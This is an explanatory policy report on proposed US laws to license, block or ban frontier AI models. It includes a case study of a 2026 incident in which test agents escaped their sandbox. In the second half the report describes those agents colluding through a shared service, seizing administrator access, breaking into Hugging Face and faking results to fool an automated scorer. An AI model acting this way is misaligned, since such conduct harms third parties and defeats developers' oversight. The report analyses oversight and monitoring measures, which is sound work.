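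Despite the suspension, Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided officials follow a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. No such process existed in June.

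## Should governments be able to license or block frontier models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control to get Claude Fable 5 off the market, because no law gave it a power designed for dangerous models. By early December several members of Congress had proposed such a power. Their bills use three kinds: refusing to let a model be released until it passes an inspection, blocking a model that an inspector finds dangerous, and banning any kind of model that no developer can make safe.

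- Under licensing, a developer can't release a model until a public authority approves it.
- Under a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the authority forbids it, usually after a test.
- A ban forbids a kind of model whatever the tests find.

Licensing and blocking differ most when officials do nothing. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year and officials have enough staff to test 12. The other eight would have to wait under licensing, but would go on sale untested if officials only had the power to block.

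The powers to license and to block also differ when the evidence is unclear. At one point, Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk did not establish whether its models were safe or dangerous. With results like these, a developer might fail to get a licence, but officials might also be unable to justify blocking the model.

### The bills in Congress

The table places five proposals on this scale. Its sources are Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) for the first three, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* for the fourth, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) for the fifth.

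| Proposal | Kind of power | Who tests or reviews | What stops a model | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Block, with binding safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | It fails the standards, or the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | Tests come before internal use too |
| MONITOR Act | Licence | Independent verification organisations | It has no approval | Approval concerns release |
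| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block, without binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government finds it dangerous | Disclosure and audits of self-improvement |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory review with a deadline | National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer hasn't carried out the NSA's recommendations | Review concerns release and major changes |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence; pause, then licence, for other advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | It is superintelligent, or has no approval | The pause covers development |

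Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, drafted it. It comes close to licensing, because a model would have to meet federal standards before anyone could use it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much goes into building them. It could require a stated level of human oversight too, and so could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

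Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The formality could help developers, because a company can normally challenge a refused licence. OpenAI had no licensing decision to challenge when it released GPT-5.6.

The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November, is harder to classify. The NSA would have 30 days to check a model for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In the example above, the eight untested models would go on sale after a delay of up to 60 days. The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also means that an overworked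 agency would approve models by default.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and license it after that. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

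Other proposals lie outside this range. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a direct response to the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". Monitoring would not stop self-improvement by itself, but officials would need to measure it before they could limit it. At the other extreme, Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. Officials would probably hesitate to withdraw a charter over one bad model, because doing so would stop all of the company's work.

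### Whether stronger state laws survive

Federal proposals changed most on preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought the preemption clause made it do more harm than good.

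In July, the two representatives moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override would take effect immediately and never expire, while the private auditing meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish.

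On 19 November Trahan switched to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The SAFE and MONITOR proposals also leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois could therefore keep its yearly audits even if federal law required fewer.

A floor is harder to apply when each law is stricter in a different respect. For example, a state might require reports of deaths within 24 hours, while a federal law might require reports of every serious breach within five days. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which law is "more protective".

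Industry still wants a single rule. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly don't apply to small businesses, so his argument is hardly relevant to those laws.

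### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework proposed evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition for selling AI to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these duties depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Congress could enact every proposal without anyone being able to carry out the most important ones.

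According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, from the same month, would apply to a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or has a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales. Most duties under the three state laws do not apply to such a company.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which leaked and which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model,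 and no other federal agency could suspend it.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are not unusual. They also appear in the July bill's definition of catastrophic risk, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Critics concentrated on how hard it would be to get an order at all, as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports:

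- Outside evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
- The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on sale.
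- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought that blocking a model would probably become harder than it is under existing law.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Much would depend on the judge. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people within a year. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, twice the draft's figure, but a judge might not consider a 1% chance a "foreseeable, near-term risk". Without deference, the judge would have to choose between the evaluator's estimate and the developer's, which would probably be lower.

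Hashim does credit the draft with better company security rules than the FRONTIER Act's, and with ways to deal with escaped models and automated AI research. A company spokesperson, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), stressed the duties to test, publish findings and undergo independent evaluation. The suspension of Fable also gives Anthropic a fair reason to want a judge involved. But other safeguards, such as written reasons and a quick appeal, can protect a company from arbitrary orders without making justified ones so hard to obtain. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

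Dario Amodei went considerably further on 30 November. The law he outlined has five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
2. Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with "employee-like access".
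4. A new model waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it helps to build a more advanced successor.
5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

In six weeks Anthropic moved from a bill mainly about testing and disclosure to proposals that would also restrain development inside the company. Amodei calls the proposals "an early outline", so the old dispute could return when they are drafted in detail. Giving the government power to block models would change little if officials again had to meet the standard of proof in the October draft.

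### How much would a 90-day wait slow things down?

If a company always uses its newest model to build the next one, the number of new models a year is 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting). The table compares no wait, the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, and the range Amodei proposes.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
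| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

If a model takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait reduces the number of generations by a third. If AI systems could build a model in a week, the same wait would reduce the number by more than 90%. A company could complete at most four generations a year, however fast the systems worked. The rule would therefore slow development relatively little now but limit it strongly in the situation that worries Amodei most, recursive self-improvement without people in control.

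The waiting period would not limit how much each generation of models improves on the last, and a company could keep using its previous model for research during it. The SAFE draft addresses both problems by giving CAISI the power to limit growth in ability, but this requires an agreed measure of ability, and the companies' own frameworks measure progress in different ways. A regulator can check a waiting period with a calendar and records of which models were used for what work.

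### Could officials judge a frontier model?

Many critics of licensing doubt that officials know enough to decide. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and few AI researchers go into government. An agency that doesn't understand a model may approve it because the company's presentation sounds competent, or reject it out of caution.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing knowledge. They can read test logs, watch a model at work inside the company and ask an engineer why a result looks odd. If the government placed ten at each of the five main American developers and paid each evaluator $500,000 a year, enough to compete for skilled people, the salaries would cost $25 million a year. That is more than CAISI's budget, but about as much as Meta invests in an hour and a half. A fee on developers could easily cover it.

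A legal duty could also fix the problems evaluators have had under voluntary arrangements. Companies now decide what evaluators may see, and some withhold access to protect their intellectual property. A statute could list the records evaluators are entitled to, forbid companies from removing an evaluator who reports bad news, and protect employees who talk to evaluators. Protecting employees matters because OpenAI dismissed a researcher over how he communicated with the outside organisation METR.

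The proposals differ on who should employ the evaluators. Under the SAFE draft, they would work for the government. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would use private verification organisations, which can pay more and hire faster. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about classified threats, since a tester who has never seen intelligence about attackers' plans can't check whether a model would help with them. For loss-of-control risks, however, knowledge of the company's own systems matters more than a clearance.

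The Institute for Security and Technology's objection to OpenAI's blueprint also applies to the bills, because evaluators can't supply tests that nobody has invented. It applies most of all to licensing, since a regulator can't reasonably require proof of safety when nobody knows how to provide it. Until better methods exist, officials could require specific precautions that they can check, such as a completed set of tests, limits on a model's permissions and a working way to shut it down.

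### Who would the rules favour?

Large companies usually have the most influence over technical rules, and they can best afford to comply. If a licence cost a developer $5 million in staff time and tests, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year and 10% for a start-up with $50 million. Slow approval would also protect models already on sale from new competitors.

The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied its heavier duties based on how much a developer had spent on AI over the previous 36 months. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters said this would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Such an exemption puts the burden of a licence mainly on incumbents, but it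 can also exempt a small, specialised model that is dangerous.

Leaving matters to the companies doesn't remove the incumbents' advantage. Incumbents already write their own safety rules, and the largest of them heard officials explain the unpublished August framework while smaller developers had to guess. Competitors and critics can at least read a bill. Anthropic first circulated its October draft privately and promised changes within days after it leaked. This is only one case, but it suggests that influence over a rule is easier to resist when the rule is public.

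The self-certified evaluators in that draft are a better example of regulatory capture than licensing is. A company that can choose among evaluators with no common standards will get lenient ones, whatever legal powers the government has. Legislators who worry about capture should therefore examine who appoints and pays the evaluators as closely as whether a model needs a licence.

### Slow statutes and quick orders

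Congress has moved slowly. By mid-September, eleven bills drawn from the June package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the House floor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". The pending bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The election made a law more likely, but not certain. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* notes that Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every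 Democrat agreed. Crowell & Moring report support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks, which are much weaker than licensing.

Most of the SAFE draft's duties would begin 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, they would apply from January 2029. At the ninefold yearly progress in Anthropic's example, models would improve by a factor of 9<sup>1.5</sup> = 27 in those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues are right to call this delay the draft's biggest problem, although some delay is hard to avoid because the regulator has to write standards and hire people who can apply them.

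Emergency powers are the main answer to this delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE draft became law. This authority would cover only models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would help when a company has already found a danger and refuses to act, or when agents are attacking other organisations. It would help less with a danger that nobody has noticed, because the evaluators and standards that might reveal it would come later.

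For those 18 months, officials would also use the power without written standards, much as they did with Fable. A good emergency clause would therefore require specific reasons, an expiry date and a hearing soon after the order takes effect. Involving judges doesn't have to slow the process, since federal courts can issue temporary orders within days or even hours. The main difficulty with the October draft was what officials would have to prove.

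Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, drew a different conclusion from the speed of AI at the December panel, where he opposed a three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". States have so far enacted frontier laws faster than Congress, so they could deal with some dangers while Congress debates. This is another reason for a federal floor.

### Does restraint help China?

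The Trump administration wants the United States to win the AI race against China and sees burdensome regulation as an obstacle, according to CSIS. Amodei shares part of this concern and rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

How much a rule helps a foreign rival depends on what it delays. A 60-day review before release delays each product by two months, but it needn't slow the training of the next model, so the developer can keep producing models at the same rate. A rule that makes developers wait before using a model to help build its successor lengthens every generation. In the table above, a company that could build a model in 30 days would fall from 12 generations a year to three under a 90-day wait, while a Chinese developer not subject to the rule could keep its pace. The argument that regulation would help China is therefore a weak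 objection to licensing and a stronger one to speed limits on self-improvement.

Chip controls make it less risky for the leading country to hold back its own models. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power might be about two years behind, so a two-month delay would use up about a twelfth of the rival's lead. But Chinese developers have rented chips abroad, and American officials suspect smuggling, so the real lead may be smaller. American licensing also can't stop people from downloading a model that a Chinese developer has published. A separate bill from Gottheimer would bar such models from government devices, but this would protect very few people outside government.

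An agreement with China would reduce this drawback more. Amodei's September plan combined export controls with international coordination. During a state visit that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei has since praised. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. In October Senator Maria Cantwell called for a secure channel with China "like the Soviet era red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

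A hotline can keep one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't show whether the other government has slowed down. Washington and Moscow set up a teletype link in 1963. Their first agreement to limit missiles came in 1972, and each side used satellites to count the other's launchers. A similar agreement on AI would need a way to monitor large training runs in both countries. Until then, if the United States limited its self-improvement research, it would depend on chip controls to preserve its lead.

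### Too much power, or too little?

Some opponents reject any new government power. Trump prefers voluntary pledges, and Mark Zuckerberg thinks customers and liability already give developers enough reason to be careful. Their best argument is that officials would have a personal reason to refuse approval too often, a familiar problem with new medicines. Everyone will know if officials approve a model that causes a disaster, but if they hold back one that would have found a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital will never know that the model could have helped.

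A deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act limits that kind of caution. A power to block limits it further, because officials must act and give a reason. But Schiff's argument against self-policing, which cites the profit motive and an industry-wide collective action problem, is also strong. A company that holds back an unsafe model needs someone who can stop its competitors from releasing theirs, and neither customers nor liability can do that before the damage occurs.

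Others think even licensing would come too late. After Amodei's November essay, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Several current employees of AI companies support his bill with Sanders. One of them, Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe. If he is right, testing a model before release is the wrong safeguard, because the company would already have built it, and thieves could steal it or it could escape during training.

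This is a good reason to regulate development as well as release, as the SAFE draft and Amodei's principles would. A ban is harder to apply than its supporters suggest. Existing models beat most people at many mental tasks, so a court would have to decide which tasks and which people count in "human cognitive ability". Testing directly whether a system could destroy humanity would be unsafe, so officials would have to stop developers well before a system could do this, using signs such as how much research a model does without human help. They would need much the same measurements and evaluators as a licensing authority, but earlier.

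## Which measures could have caught or stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the attack grew out of that test. A regulator with power only over releases would therefore have had no decision to make. Outsiders now know enough about the attack to ask whether each measure could have prevented it, revealed it sooner or imposed a consequence for it. The answers are judgements about what would have happened under different rules.

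### What happened

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn software flaws into working attacks. The company ran it without the filters that customers' models have, as is usual in such tests. Most of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, estimates that the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

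Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they left notes for one another through a shared internal service and eventually found a way onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

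Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information that would help them fool ExploitGym's automated scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that.

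| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alarm goes off; on-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After another alarm, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after making repairs |
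| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A further alarm goes off as agents break into OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the company that caused it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others.

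Outside review covered only part of this account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the scope, which excluded its safeguards and its response. The dates of the warnings therefore come from OpenAI alone, though there is little reason to think it invented them, since they embarrass the company.

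### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's framework applied in July, but it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. To measure danger, the framework also called for tests that show a model's full abilities, and this testing helped create a danger. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use but called the proposed safeguards inadequate.

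OpenAI had mostly used its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that the escaped model was never monitored. OpenAI now says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but METR didn't check the claim, and it is easier to design an alarm for an attack one has already studied.

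An alarm also helps only if staff act on it. OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the attack but let the test continue, and the company's framework at the time did not clearly require them to stop. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August for top-priority alerts, they would probably have had to pause the test. With both that rule and the monitoring in place, OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack.

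OpenAI's later review found that models had earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. Correcting it at that earlier stage might have made the alarms unnecessary. In preliminary experiments after the attack, agents' tendency to break into off-limits systems also fell by more than 99% when they received the instructions and software setup of OpenAI's commercial coding product.

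### Whistleblowers and letters

An employee could have raised the alarm as early as 26 May, 46 days before the attack. Staff did investigate the warnings, so secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't see the significance of the agents' messages. Legal protection helps people who understand a danger but fear the consequences of reporting it. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed, says he had been raising concerns about monitoring, but it is not known whether he or anyone else foresaw this attack.

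A whistleblower who foresaw the attack could have written to California's attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to stop a test. The law would also have protected the whistleblower only if they had reasonable cause to believe that agents passing notes posed a catastrophic danger. A report might have revealed the problem sooner, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the attack.

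The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out only after the attack, and even an earlier letter could not have revealed activity that its writers didn't know about. On 4 September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws published their own letter. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked companies to negotiate a common voluntary framework for pacing AI, with outside verification. They didn't want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

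### Why limits on chips and power would have missed it

A compute threshold could have brought OpenAI under a law such as SB 53, but the threshold itself wouldn't have provided supervision of a test. A limit on hardware probably wouldn't have constrained the attack either. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model, 200,000 chips could run 500,000 agents, so 1,200 agents would need about 480 chips. Those chips would draw 0.72 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each.

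The real model's size isn't public, so this estimate is rough. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the message board. By the same calculation, 20,000 agents would need 8,000 chips and 12 megawatts, still below 20 megawatts, the lowest data-centre limit in the 2026 measures described earlier. Tighter limits might have delayed the model's training, but they couldn't have distinguished this test from a harmless one.

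### Would anyone have had to report it?

Reporting rules could have helped most after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that discovery had counted as a reportable incident, the deadlines would have been:

- 8 July under New York's 72-hour rule, which takes effect in 2027
- 10 July under the five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches in the European Code, which OpenAI has signed
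- 20 July under California's 15-day rule, a week after the attack ended.

The attack probably wasn't a reportable incident under California's SB 53. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, written when the bill passed, listed autonomous cyberattacks among the incidents that companies must report, but the statute is narrower. Since nobody was hurt, the duty to report would depend on whether a model had seriously deceived OpenAI. METR found small-scale fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but the agents were usually trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

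The European rules cover a broader range of harm but largely exempt models used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack might have given the European AI Office a reason to ask questions, but the Office couldn't impose fines until 2 August. Even a prompt report would have left officials only one to three days to understand the problem and persuade OpenAI to stop. After 20 July, reporting rules would have added little because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

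OpenAI has since proposed closing part of the gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach other organisations' systems. This rule would also make OpenAI's competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI already does.

### The lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Both are much older and more general than SB 53. His choice fits the view that SB 53 offered no easy case, though he could have had other reasons for it.

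Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major developer has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the dispute.

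California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is too little to have much effect on OpenAI. A court order to change its testing or give up profits could matter far more.

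Other officials have put pressure on OpenAI without suing. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint demand for answers by several states. It says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had never offered it to the public. The mistake is understandable, because much of the debate about AI rules has been about releases.

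### An auditor, an evaluator or a veto

An annual audit would probably have come at the wrong time. An auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had about a one in eight chance (46 ÷ 365) of arriving in the 46 days between the first warning and the attack. She might still have noticed earlier that OpenAI had no clear rule for stopping a test. But an Illinois-style audit would only have held OpenAI to its own promises, and OpenAI had promised little about when to stop a test.

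An embedded evaluator would have had a much better chance. An evaluator with no stake in the test's results could have seen the alarm on 27 June and asked why the test was still running. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot in six days if they can read agents' messages and reasoning. But METR already knew an attack had taken place, and it had to rely heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts. An evaluator in June would have had to pick out the important messages without that knowledge, and could only have advised OpenAI to stop. The companies didn't promise embedded evaluators until September.

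Evaluators can also help after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations to examine root causes, such as whether a particular training run reinforced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. It concedes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR also depended on OpenAI's invitation, without the legal powers to obtain evidence that American air-crash investigators have.

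A government power to block internal use of a model could have prevented the attack, but only if it also covered tests. The draft SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally, but in this case the test itself went wrong. Officials would also have had to act quickly, because OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the shared service.

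A standing rule would work better than an order when there is so little time. It could require testing to stay paused after an escape until someone outside the testing team had approved the fixes. This would probably have delayed the attack and might have prevented it. But the reviewer could have made the same mistake as OpenAI, which fixed the known weaknesses without anticipating that agents would find another.

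### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that seems designed for such an event. On 6 August, Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by advanced models as a reason to pass it that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The attack may have prompted the sponsors to introduce the bill, but it probably didn't shape the wording, because the text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything.

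The bill would require a company to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

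The bill might not have applied in July, mainly because of how it defines an incident. The definition includes loss of control, hiding actions from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, but only when these happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, so OpenAI would have had a good argument that the bill didn't apply. The department could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live systems were not, but the bill doesn't put that limit on "other structured testing".

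The bill covers only companies that offer such an AI system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI would qualify through its commercial models, but the bill also doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's duties would extend to a model that no outsider can use.

Even without these obstacles, the bill would have done little to prevent the attack. The department can order a shutdown only after an incident, and a report due 15 days after the 27 June alarm would not have been required until 12 July, the second day of the attack. OpenAI could already have stopped the test in June, but it had no rule requiring it to.

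A tested shutdown procedure might have helped after the attack. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with this family of models. On 29 July it found another version and shut that down too. Until then, it can't have been sure that it had stopped every copy.

Congress could fix the main gap with a short amendment that exempts only conduct that stays inside the test environment and states that the bill's duties cover unreleased models. Companies would object if they had to report every odd result in a test, since finding odd results is the purpose of testing. Limiting the reporting duty to cases where a model reaches another organisation's systems would meet most of that objection, but it would exclude the warnings of June and early July.

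### The instruments compared

The last three columns are judgements about July 2026.

| Instrument | Status at the time | Prevent the attack? | Reveal it sooner? | Impose a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary, in use | No; probably yes with the later monitoring and pause rule | No; probably yes with the later monitoring | Only inside OpenAI |
| Protected whistleblower | Partial protection in California | Unlikely | Possibly, if someone understood the danger | Indirectly |
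| Open letter | No legal force | No | No | Political pressure |
| Compute threshold | In force, as a trigger for other duties | No | No | Not by itself |
| Energy limit | A few local and state limits | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | In force | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| EU incident rules | Duties in force; fines from August | Unlikely | Possibly, if they covered the internal breach | Doubtful |
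| Outside auditor | No legal duty yet | Unlikely | Unlikely | A critical report |
| Embedded evaluator | Not yet promised | Only by persuading OpenAI | Probably | Only by informing others |
| Power to block internal use | Proposed | Possibly, if it covered tests | Only with inspectors inside | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not yet introduced | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful as introduced |

### Would the next case look like this one?

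OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but Bonta calls it predictable. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that agents often exceed their limits, although few of those cases can have been as large as this one. The attack may also be unusually easy to reconstruct, because the agents left readable messages and often wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. Monitoring and embedded evaluators would be less useful against a model whose reasoning people couldn't read.

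Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the models "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argues that people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task the models had been told to do. She sees the attack as an engineering failure for which the company that built the test is responsible. That would strengthen the case for liability and for secure testing standards. It wouldn't make the attack less dangerous to Hugging Face, because the agents still entered its systems.

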